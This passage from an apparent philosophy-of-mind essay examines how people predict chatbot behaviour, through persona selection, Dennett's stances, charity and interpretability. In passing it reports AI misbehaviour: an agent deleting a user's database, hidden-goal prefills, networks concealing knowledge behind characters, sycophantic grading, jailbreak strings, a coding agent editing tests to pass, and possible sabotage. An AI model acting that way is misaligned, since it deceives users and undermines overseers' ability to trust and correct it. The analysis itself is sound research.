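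Such features also affect what the model writes. When researchers activated features for sarcasm or secrecy, the Assistant became sarcastic or secretive. In versions of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave broadly, Wang and colleagues found a feature they could use to increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. One would expect this if the training on insecure code had made an existing kind of character more likely.

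Marks and colleagues point out a bias in this evidence. Features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training creates, so researchers may mostly find features that fit the persona selection model. They cite one comparison in which under 1 per cent of features were new after post-training, but these included important ones for refusing requests and for answering questions about the model's emotions.

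A feature for panic might explain why an agent like Lemkin's would write "I panicked", and perhaps why it would act rashly. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to reason worse when it did. A user who imagined panicking in its place would have predicted this correctly, but the correct prediction wouldn't show that anything in the network felt panic.

### Where the character stops being human

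Characters learned from human text are not necessarily human-like, because that text also contains HAL 9000, the Terminator and many chatbots, and the network learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Someone who imagined having a secret goal would be unlikely to think of paperclips unless they knew that example. To predict the model's answer, they would have to think like an author choosing a goal for an AI character rather than like the character.

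The Assistant also makes mistakes that no similar person would make. Chatbots that could do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model by comparing such mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it himself. Either way, he would still be trying to write a believable character. It would be different if he were using the number to send a coded message. Marks and colleagues think chatbots' strange mistakes are usually like the novelist's own mistakes.

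Marks and colleagues explain Claude Haiku 4.5's confused answer about 3 + 5 in a similar way. The network may represent the Assistant both as knowledgeable and as someone who answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, like an actor given contradictory directions. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings of apparent nonsense that can make some models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues compare using these strings to getting the author drunk.

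These explanations are plausible, and they let the persona selection model stand. But if every strange answer is the network's failure to play a human-like part, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against the model. The explanations also don't help the user much. In the notation used earlier, someone who simulates the Assistant perfectly will still have a process error whenever the network plays it badly, and he needs to know about networks to predict when that will happen.

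The character can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far models' internal activity moved from the region associated with the Assistant, and found that this distance predicted harmful or bizarre behaviour. Emotionally vulnerable users and conversations that asked the model to reflect on its own processes often drove this drift. A user who questions a model at length about how it works, hoping to simulate it better, may therefore change the character he is trying to understand.

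### The cake and the omelette

A character may also act on information that she should not have. Suppose that in a story, Alice says she is going to bake a cake and goes to the kitchen. Bob feels guilty about the omelette he had that morning. When Alice opens the fridge, her next line may show that she knows about the omelette, even though nobody has told her.

In real life, Alice's reaction depends on what she believes and what is in the fridge. She expects to find eggs and will be surprised if there are none. Bob's private guilt doesn't affect her reaction. But a network predicting the story has his guilt in its input, and writers tend to leave out details that don't matter. The most obvious reason to mention the omelette is that Bob used up the eggs. The network can therefore predict that Alice will complain about missing eggs without keeping track of her beliefs or what is in the fridge.

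This shortcut often gives the right answer, so it is hard to detect. It would fail if Bob had eaten two eggs out of a dozen and felt guilty only because his doctor had told him to eat fewer. A real Alice would find ten eggs and start baking. The network might still have her complain, because an omelette mentioned at this point in a story usually matters to the plot. A reader who simulated Alice would then be wrong about her next words, even if he imagined her beliefs and kitchen correctly.

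The same thing could affect the Assistant. If the training examples mostly show assistants who complete their tasks without false starts, a network may learn to write an Assistant who already knows whatever the task requires. When asked to fix a web page, this Assistant might assume that the page uses a popular programming tool, whereas a new employee would ask which tool it uses. A user who imagines being that employee will expect a question that the Assistant may not ask.

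This is an argument about what training encourages, and the example is not an experiment. A network could learn to keep characters' knowledge separate if that improved its predictions, and developers also train models to admit ignorance. Still, Alice's knowledge is separate from Bob's because they have two brains, whereas a network has to learn that separation. The persona view makes it easy to miss the errors that can result.

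### Whether the network has aims of its own

If the Assistant is a character, something other than the character may decide what it does. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, which differ in how much a person could predict by understanding the Assistant alone.

| View | Where the system's aims come from | Is understanding the Assistant enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked shoggoth | The network has alien aims and plays the Assistant to serve them | No |
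| Router | A simple mechanism switches between characters in a way that serves some aim | Not always |
| Operating system | Only the characters have aims | Yes, apart from faults in how the network plays them |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character is playing the Assistant for its own purposes | No, but one could try to simulate the actor |
| Narrative | The network is writing a story that may go somewhere the Assistant does not intend | No |

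People who hold the first view often draw the network as a shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) wearing a friendly mask. If they are right, even years of good behavior by the Assistant could be a poor guide to what the system would do in a new situation.

The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a data file, it showed no sign of having aims outside conversations, which counts against the strongest shoggoth view. Two other tests count against the opposite extreme. In the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the result that led to its preferred task even while writing the user's words. The same model always changed the subject when it was given the beginning of a recipe for a biological weapon, laid out as a document instead of a conversation. Defenders of the shoggoth view can explain these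 two results by saying that the network itself has preferences, while defenders of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes.

On the router view, a system could mislead people without any monster. Suppose a network has learned two characters, one whose knowledge runs to 2025 and one whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a dishonest version of the first character, or it could switch to the second whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The second character doesn't know who won, so a user who simulated it would correctly conclude that it was being honest, even though the system as a whole would be hiding what it knows.

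A chatbot trained to keep users talking might work in the same way. It could try out different characters until one held the user's interest, even though none of the characters wanted to keep the user talking. Simulating the current character would not reveal what the system was doing, and one would have to compare many conversations to find out.

### What reinforcement training may do

The persona view is most plausible for systems that learn mainly from human text, and reinforcement learning could make it less plausible. Game-playing networks have used reinforcement learning to become superhuman at chess and Go without seeing any human games, and any aims they have didn't come from characters in stories. Language models might acquire aims in the same way if developers train them for long enough on tasks with checkable results.

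Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect human-like characters to survive post-training. First, post-training may mostly bring out what a network has already learned, though the evidence for this is mixed. Second, a network that can already play characters with goals can easily do well in post-training by playing a suitable one. They compare this to how wings, flippers and hands evolved from the same forelimb bones rather than from scratch.

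The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a problem with simulating the character. A bat's wing comes from the same ancestral limb as a human hand, but nobody could learn to fly by thinking about hands. One reader of the post expects long training to change the Assistant in a similar way, so that it remains continuous with the original character but resembles nobody in the pretraining text. Simulating it would then fail even though the user was still dealing with a character.

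Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. They expect post-training to keep growing and think the persona selection model could become much less useful. Its hardest test would probably be training on tasks that no person in the training text ever did, such as running factories in hundreds of places from sensor readings.

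### What we are talking to

If simulating the Assistant predicted its behaviour very well, that would show that the network consistently writes the Assistant as a certain kind of person, but not that the Assistant believes or feels anything. Predicting what Elizabeth Bennet will do doesn't show that she believes or feels anything either. By the definitions given earlier, a reader can't strictly simulate her, only the person she would be if she existed.

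Some philosophers think we should treat chatbots this way. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' output is literally meaningless but meaningful within a fiction. On this view, a user can learn a great deal by playing along, without supposing that anyone is there. Marks and colleagues similarly recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, partly because a network might otherwise generate an Assistant character who resents its treatment and sabotages its developer's work.

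Elizabeth Bennet's wishes never affect anything outside the novel, but a network's representation of the Assistant as wanting to finish a task may lead an agent to run commands on a real database. A functionalist therefore has a better case for saying that the Assistant wants something than for saying that Elizabeth does. The case is weaker for feelings, both for the reasons that made functionalism about feelings more controversial and because the mimicry argument applies to the Assistant's words whoever we take the speaker to be.

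In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we are talking to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief that it is raining if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining, whether or not the system really believes it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers sidesteps the interesting problems because his account leaves out experience. That objection is fair if one wants to know whether the Assistant deserves sympathy, but quasi-beliefs work quite well for predicting what it will do next, provided its behaviour is stable enough to interpret.

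Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory. He rejects the abstract model because it takes part in a vast number of conversations at once, and the particular machine because a service may use several machines for one conversation. Jonathan Birch is more sceptical. According to Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Birch thinks that because the processing is so scattered, no lasting mind corresponds to the character, which exists only as a projection in the user's mind. Keeling and Street argue against him.

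*Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* defends Chalmers by comparing the character to an online shopping cart. Many machines around the world may store and update the cart, yet it is real, and the customer can rely on finding her shoes in it tomorrow. The comparison shows that something can persist without staying on one machine, but not that a mind can. A shopping cart is nothing more than what it contains and what customers can do with it, and much of the disagreement between Birch and Chalmers is about whether the same is true of a mind.

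Identifying the character with the conversation thread helps someone predict a model, even if no mind corresponds to the thread, because the thread determines what the predictor should imagine knowing. If Lemkin had opened a new thread without any saved notes, he would have met a character with the same manners and training, but one that had never deleted his database or promised him anything.

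## Attributing beliefs to a model without simulating it

When a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating in a room at 18, we can explain this by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 and believes the room is colder. We don't need to imagine being a thermostat to say this, and doing so wouldn't help. Perhaps users can also attribute beliefs and wants to a language model without putting themselves in its place. They would then need another reason to trust their predictions, because they could no longer rely on the model being like them.

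### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do and illustrated them with a chess computer. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. This should work for anything in principle, but nobody could find the next move by following currents through millions of transistors. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the computer works as its designers intended. If she knows that the program plays a stored opening, she can predict its first few moves without knowing anything about the transistors.

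A chess player who takes the intentional stance towards a computer opponent treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever would best achieve its goals if those beliefs were true. If it can safely take her queen, she expects it to do so. This is much easier than studying the program, but the prediction fails if a programming error makes the computer resign when it is winning.

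The intentional stance relies on the target being rational rather than similar to the predictor. In the earlier notation, simulation works when the predictor's process f gives about the same results as the target's process g. The intentional stance works when g gives about the same results as r, the rational choice, and the predictor can find out what r is. In chess, for example, she could consult a stronger program instead of using her own ability to play. People usually work out for themselves what is rational, so they may often simulate to some extent when they take the intentional stance, but they don't have to.

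*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post from 2024, argues that the intentional stance is the best one for language models. It claims that the physical and design stances hardly help someone writing prompts, partly because developers train a model to find its own solution to a task instead of programming one. The post underrates the design stance. One can still ask what the training rewarded, much as McCoy and colleagues predicted models' errors from the task of predicting the next token. Someone who assumed only that models were rational would have had no reason to expect those errors.

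A reader of the post raised a subtler problem. We say that both people and thermostats "want" things, but we don't expect a thermostat to make long-term plans. We assume different things about each when we use the word, and we would have to learn what to assume about language models. A user who bases these assumptions on herself, for example by assuming that an agent that wants to finish a task will also get bored with it, is again relying on the model being similar to her.

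### Davidson's principle of charity

Donald Davidson asked how someone could interpret a speaker while knowing nothing about her language or her beliefs. Suppose she says a certain sentence whenever it rains. The interpreter can't tell what the sentence means without assuming something about her beliefs, and can't tell what she believes without knowing what the sentence means. Davidson proposed the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that most of her beliefs are true and fit together reasonably well. On that assumption, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

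Charity therefore requires the interpreter to assume that the speaker shares most of their beliefs, but not that the speaker reached them in the same way. This often works well with chatbots. If a British user asks for a biscuit recipe and gets one for something like a scone, the charitable reading is that the model is using "biscuit" in the American sense, not that it has a false belief about British baking.

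Charitable interpretation works less well when no sensible reading makes the words true, as when Anthropic's shopkeeping agent promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer. A charitable interpreter can attribute some false beliefs, so one such case is not a serious problem. Opposite answers to two wordings of the same question are more serious, because the interpreter then has no reason, based on charity, to treat either answer as the model's belief. The interpreter must also assume that the speaker is generally sincere. If training has taught a model to write what users like to read, a charitable reader may mistake flattery for a belief.

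### Working out the answer oneself

In Heal's co-cognition, one predicts what someone will conclude by thinking about the same subject oneself. A user who works out that 347 × 28 is 9,716 can expect a current model to give the same answer. A lawyer can similarly predict what a model will say when asked whether a sixteen-year-old must honor an agreement to buy a sports car. She reasons that minors can usually get out of contracts for things they don't need, and expects a competent model to say so.

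Co-cognition assumes that the other thinker is competent at the task, but not that it does the task the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do clock addition, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data, and got those right but most new ones wrong. Later it learned a general method, which involved placing the numbers on a circle. Someone who predicted its answers to new problems by doing the sums herself would have done badly at the earlier stage and well at the later one, even if she knew nothing about the circle.

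Suppose the user answers a fraction p of questions correctly and the model a fraction q, and that their mistakes are independent. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability s. The chance that the user's own answer matches the model's is

m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)s.

If she is right 95 per cent of the time, the model is right 98 per cent of the time, and they never make the same mistake, her predictions succeed 93 per cent of the time. If she is always right, they succeed 98 per cent of the time, and the 2 per cent she misses are the questions the model gets wrong. However good she is at the subject, co-cognition will never lead her to expect a mistake on a question she has answered correctly, which is a serious limitation for someone deciding whether to rely on a model. She also has to solve the problem herself to make the prediction, so she may no longer need the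 model's answer.

Remembering your own past mistakes won't help you much in predicting a model's errors when those errors have no human counterpart. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which models that had learned that A is B failed to recognise that B is A, and models of about GPT-4o's quality that could not solve simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle. Newer models may not make these mistakes. In law, chatbots have sometimes supported a sound conclusion with a court case that doesn't exist. A lawyer who worked out the answer properly herself would predict the conclusion, but she would have no reason to think of the case.

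### Whether models have beliefs and desires

A user can predict what a thermostat will do by attributing beliefs to it, without thinking that it has any. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models really have beliefs, desires and intentions. Their two tests are whether a model has internal states that represent the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories and argue that models meet all of them. The conditions are that the state carries information about the world, affects what the system does, plays a part in something like ordinary reasoning, has a structure that mirrors what it represents, and comes from a process of selection.

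Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They never showed it the board or told it the rules, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, so the activity carried information about the board.

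A probe might pick up information that the network never uses. To check this, the researchers altered the network's activity to match a different position, and the model's moves changed to suit it. In another test, they removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model played those games just as well as the others, so it can't have only memorised games.

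The evidence for the last two conditions comes from elsewhere. When Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical colour codes for certain shades of red, it could work out the codes for blues. This suggests it had learned from text how colours relate to one another. As for selection, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training keeps the parameters that reduce prediction errors, somewhat as evolution keeps useful traits.

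This is a good case for saying that Othello-GPT represents the board. It is less clear how far the result extends, because Othello is a very small domain with exact rules. Later work also suggests that the model chooses moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of their conditions, though they think language models meet them much better.

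They find the evidence about action weaker. Interpretationists, among whom they include Dennett and Davidson, think that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require internal states that play the right part in producing that behaviour. On either view, the system must act in a reasonably stable way. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence that models act this way, since they break a task into steps, write code, test it, and try something else when the tests fail.

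On the other side, users set the agents' goals, and each session typically starts without memories of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's argument that current training gives models only shallow tendencies, which a prompt can easily change. The fact that users set the goals does not seem very worrying, since a waiter who wants to bring a customer soup only because the customer ordered it still wants to bring it.

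Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. If a waiter brought soup to customers who said "May I have the soup?" and a chair to those who said "Could I have the soup?", we would start to doubt that he was trying to serve them. Similarly, if slight changes in a prompt make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see what goal it could be pursuing.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies to the objection that a model's answers are too inconsistent for it to have beliefs and desires. The first is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This might justify the attributions, but a user could then infer little about the agent in one conversation from what she learned about the agent in another. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different answers. The inconsistency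 would then be evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs. This reply is more useful because it makes predictions about new conversations. But almost any answer might please somebody, so one has to say in advance what would please this user. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires.

### Shallow and deep mental states

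The answer may also depend on the mental state in question. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, distinguishes "deep" concepts, which require a particular mechanism, from "shallow" ones, which mostly concern what a system does. People with aphantasia report having few or no mental images, yet many of them can accurately judge how an object would look when rotated. We say that they do the task without mental imagery, rather than with an unusual kind of it, which suggests that mental imagery is a deep concept. Shevlin thinks nausea is also deep, while belief and desire are shallow enough that a machine might have them.

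Shevlin uses this distinction to compare three views of language models. On the "mindless machines" view, models have no mental states and people should not attribute any to them. Its defenders often argue that a full account of the computation leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Shevlin replies that we can describe how a person detects heat in terms of nerve cells or in terms of what the process is for, and neither description makes the other redundant.

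On the "mere roleplayers" view, attributing beliefs to a chatbot is useful but not literally true, as with a character in a novel. Shevlin asks why it should be useful. We can predict characters in novels because their authors have minds and understand people. If a chatbot has no mental states, something else must explain why we can predict it. An obvious explanation is that the model learned from text written by people, who did have minds. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than current assistants, which take in new information and act consistently on it. But a chess computer also responds consistently to new information within its game, so the argument shows that the network must somehow keep track of its situation, as Othello-GPT does, but doesn't seem to show that roleplay is the wrong description of the character.

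Shevlin's third view is that models are "minimal cognitive agents", with states that resemble beliefs and desires to some degree. Human beliefs vary too. Someone with Capgras delusion, for example, may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife but not work out what else would follow. One can therefore ask how well a model's state responds to evidence, how widely the model uses it in reasoning, and whether it has any emotional weight, rather than whether it is a belief. A language model's states cover most of what people write about, unlike a chess computer's, which are useful only for chess.

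Putting the question this way helps because each answer supports a different prediction. For instance, if a model uses a piece of information in many kinds of reasoning, a user can expect that information to affect a travel plan as well as the answer to a quiz question. She doesn't have to decide whether the model has enough of the other features to be a believer.

### Reading attitudes from a network's activity

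Researchers might avoid guessing at a model's beliefs and goals by looking for them inside the network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this project propositional interpretability. It studies propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Researchers would have to identify both the proposition and the system's attitude toward it. Knowing which concepts are active doesn't settle the proposition, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has starting a war as its goal.

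Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", which would list a system's important attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might start with the goal of winning. It might then record a judgment, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, followed by the goal of making that move. Davidson's interpreter had only a speaker's behaviour as evidence. In 1974 David Lewis proposed a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the speaker. Nobody knows this much about a person, but researchers can record everything that happens in a network, so they are much closer to the position of Lewis's interpreter.

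Methods for examining a model's internals are still far from giving us a record of its thoughts. Meng and colleagues located the activity that led a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and edited the network so that it wrote "Rome". The edited model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as if its belief had changed. But when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer with the Eiffel Tower. A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome would presumably have done both.

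Researchers usually have to train a new probe for each proposition, using examples already known to be true or false, so probes suit beliefs better than goals. Sparse auto-encoders are separate networks that represent a model's activity as a small number of active features out of millions. They can find features that nobody thought to look for, but these mostly seem to be concepts rather than whole propositions. Researchers using this method on Claude 3 Sonnet found a feature that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a trait of the model rather than a goal of flattering people.

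Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such methods can't identify a model's attitudes unless researchers also study how it behaves in many different situations. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. A builder may believe that a job will take two weeks, but accept that it will take three when he promises a finishing date. If he were chatting to a friend, he would say two. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. When a probe finds a proposition marked as true, researchers can't tell from that result whether the model believes the proposition or accepts it. To find out, they would have to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see what the model does.

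A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect what experts widely believe, because the two coincide in most of the examples used to train it. Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and the earlier text in the conversation. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues found, without looking inside the models, that reading and debating changed both the opinions models stated and the choices they made.

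The objection is strong against anyone who relies on probes alone, but weaker against the Othello experiment, which already combined the two approaches by changing the network's activity and watching its moves. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behaviour can mislead too, since a model may act differently when it detects a test. They also accept that research on internal mechanisms is worthwhile, so they disagree with Chalmers mostly about where to start.

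### Four predictions about a weak essay

Suppose a student gives a chatbot a weak essay and writes, "I wrote this. What mark would you give it?" The chatbot praises the essay and gives it 8 out of 10, though her teachers would give it 4. In a new conversation, she pastes in the same essay and writes, "I wrote this, and I think it's terrible. What mark would you give it?"

Someone who simulates the chatbot asks himself why he would praise a weak essay to its author, and thinks he would do it to spare her feelings. She now sounds discouraged and needs more kindness, so he expects the chatbot to give the essay a mark of 8 or 9.

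Someone taking the intentional stance starts with what an honest and helpful assistant should believe and want. A charitable interpreter assumes that the assistant gave the essay 8 because it believes the essay deserves 8. The writer's low opinion of her own work gives the assistant little reason to change that belief, so the interpreter expects the mark to stay at about 8.

Someone who takes the design stance asks what training rewarded. If, during preference alignment, people tended to choose responses that agreed with them, training will have made agreement more likely. The first prompt hints that the student hopes for praise, but the second invites the chatbot to agree that the essay is terrible, so the mark should fall, perhaps to 4.

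Researchers who can inspect the network might find that a feature for flattery was active before the network gave the first mark, and that suppressing this feature lowered the mark to 5. They could then run the network on the second prompt, check the feature before any words appear, and predict a high mark if it is active and a low one if it isn't. This prediction is easier because they have already seen how the network responds internally to the new prompt. It could still be wrong if they have mislabelled the feature. A feature that represents agreeing with the user, for example, could be fully active while the mark falls.

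Another prompt helps separate the predictions. This time the student says that she thinks the essay is brilliant and that a stranger wrote it.

| Method | Assumed reason for the praise | "I wrote this, and I think it's terrible" | "A stranger wrote this, and I think it's brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Kindness to the author | 8 or 9 | About 4 |
| Intentional stance | Belief that the essay is good | About 8 | About 8 |
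| Design stance | Training that rewarded agreement | About 4 | 8 or 9 |
| Inspection of activity | A feature that seems to produce flattery | High if the feature is active | High if the feature is active |

Comparing these predictions would require running each prompt many times in fresh conversations. Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. The first changed prompt is not a very severe test by itself. If the mark fell a little, the chatbot might only be treating the author's opinion as evidence about her essay, as a reasonable teacher could. That explanation would be much less plausible if the mark fell to 4 when the student disliked the essay and rose to 9 when she liked it.

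Even then, the result would be stronger evidence against the assumed reason for the praise than against the method. The person simulating could instead imagine being a courtier who agrees with everyone, and someone taking the intentional stance could say that the chatbot wants to agree with its user. Both would then make the same predictions as the design stance, so one would have to check which method gave the right answer before anyone knew the result, and which kept doing so with new prompts. The design stance has some advantage if its assumption comes from records of what people preferred during training, because the other two would have taken theirs from the behaviour they were trying to explain.

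None of these marks would show whether the chatbot had registered that the essay was weak. To test that, the student could give it the essay and a better one, without saying who wrote either or what she thinks of them, and ask it to choose the one more likely to win a competition. If it reliably picked the better essay over many such pairs, it had information about quality that its praise did not reflect. If it did no better than chance, it probably wasn't flattering her, because it couldn't tell good essays from bad ones.

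## Machine theory of mind and whether models read minds as people do

Someone who doesn't trust her own mind as a guide to another's could use a program instead. Researchers in machine theory of mind develop programs that infer what an agent believes or wants from what it does, and study whether language models can do this too. A program that has never been hungry or tired can't mistakenly attribute its own hunger or tiredness to the agent, but it needs some basis other than such feelings for its inferences.

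### Working backwards from an action

In 2009, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a method they called inverse planning. An ordinary planning program starts from an agent's beliefs and desires and works out what the agent should do. Inverse planning starts from what the agent did and works out which beliefs and desires would have made that likely. Saxe had earlier argued that people's mistakes about other minds suggest that they use a theory, and inverse planning is a theory of that kind written as a program. Its central formula is

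P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d),

where b is a belief, d is a desire and a is an action. For each combination of belief and desire, the program multiplies how probable the combination was beforehand by how probable it makes the action. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which a character called Jason stands next to a closed box, fifty steps from a covered basket. Suppose one holds apples and the other oranges, and Jason can't see inside either but has a belief about which is which. If he walks to the basket, which fruit does he want?

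The program first has to plan on Jason's behalf. Suppose the fruit he wants is worth 3 points more to him than the other, and the walk costs him 1 point (all the figures here are invented). If he thinks his fruit is in the basket, walking there is 2 points better than opening the box. If he thinks it is in the box, walking is 4 points worse. Since people don't always do what is best for them, the program turns this advantage into a probability:

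P(basket) = 1 / (1 + exp(−advantage)).

An advantage of 2 gives 88 per cent, and an advantage of −4 gives 2 per cent. Suppose also that 70 per cent of people prefer apples and we have no idea what Jason believes.

| Jason wants | He believes the basket holds | Probability before he moves | Chance that he would walk to the basket | Probability after he walks there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Apples | 35% | 88% | 69% |
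| Apples | Oranges | 35% | 2% | 1% |
| Oranges | Oranges | 15% | 88% | 29% |
| Oranges | Apples | 15% | 2% | 1% |

The probability that Jason wants apples is still 70 per cent, so we learn nothing from the walk alone about which fruit he prefers. We do learn that he almost certainly thinks his favourite is in the basket. If we then find out that he believes the basket holds oranges, only the second and third rows remain possible, and the probability that he wants oranges rises to 95 per cent. Davidson's interpreter had the same difficulty in interpreting a speaker's words.

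In later work, Baker and others applied the method to beliefs and desires together. In their best-known example, a student walks past a Korean food truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping to find a third truck there, one he likes better than the other two.

Like the intentional stance, inverse planning requires the target to plan fairly rationally. It doesn't require the target to resemble the observer, so one could try it on a language model, such as a coding agent that gets a failing test to pass by editing the test instead of the program. An agent that only wanted the test to pass would be much more likely to do that than one that wanted a working program.

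Somebody has to tell the program how much effort each action takes and which desires are possible. Reading ten thousand lines of code is tedious for a person, so if a colleague skipped a file, we might infer that she was avoiding the effort. We don't know whether a model has anything like effort. A researcher who estimates it by asking what she would find tiresome is relying on her own perspective again. And if the real cause of an answer is missing from her list, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's bias towards "No" in arithmetic, the program will divide all the probability among the wrong explanations.

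### Learning from an agent's past

Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind took a different approach in 2018. They trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simple artificial agents that moved around a small grid collecting coloured objects. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarised its behaviour so far in the current one, and a third used both summaries to predict what the agent would do next. After training on many agents, ToMnet could make useful predictions about an unfamiliar one from a few episodes of its behaviour.

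The researchers who built ToMnet did not program in the idea that agents have beliefs. But when they moved an object that an agent could no longer see, in a version of the Sally-Anne task, ToMnet predicted that the agent would tend to go back to the old place. It had apparently learned from observing agents with limited sight that what they do depends on what they have seen.

ToMnet has no built-in assumption that agents are rational, so it could learn to predict one that always turns left for no reason. The similarity condition still applies, but for the predictions to hold, the target has to resemble the agents in ToMnet's training data rather than the observer.

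This makes the approach promising for language models. Researchers could train a network on the recorded answers of hundreds of models, show it some answers from a new one, and have it predict the rest. Binder and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained GPT-4o on facts about Llama's behaviour. Many models learn from much the same text, so records of other models may be a better guide to a new one than human intuition is. But the predictions could fail for a model that developers had trained in a new way, and they wouldn't explain the behaviour they predicted. Lemkin might use such a network to estimate how often an agent was likely to delete data, but not to find out whether it would regret doing so.

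### The first tests of language models

Language models can answer questions about stories, so researchers could give them the tests that psychologists had written for children. Michal Kosinski tested eleven models on stories in which a character doesn't see someone move an object, or finds a container with a misleading label. Keller and Eisenmann report that he used forty new tasks, written by a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis, to prevent the models from reproducing answers from their training data. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tests don't measure it.

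In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on slightly altered versions of Kosinski's stories. GPT-3.5 was the best model in the version of Kosinski's study then available. In the original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside it. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

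| Version of the story | What Sam should believe is in the bag | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her that it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

The answers could also depend on trivial details. When the bag was transparent and the prompt said that Sam loves eating what she has found, "popcorn" was the more probable word. An accidental extra space in an earlier version of the prompt had made "chocolate" more probable.

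Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 3 × 7 but can't do 213 × 261, we shouldn't credit it with 99 per cent of the ability to multiply, because it probably hasn't learned a general method. That seems right, but someone can also fail a test of mindreading for reasons unrelated to minds. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of the errors on Ullman's stories came from gaps in models' knowledge of the world. A model that had never seen a transparent bag might not infer that Sam could see the popcorn, and spelling this out corrected many errors. This explanation works less well for the friend's advice, because Ullman states outright that Sam believes her friend.

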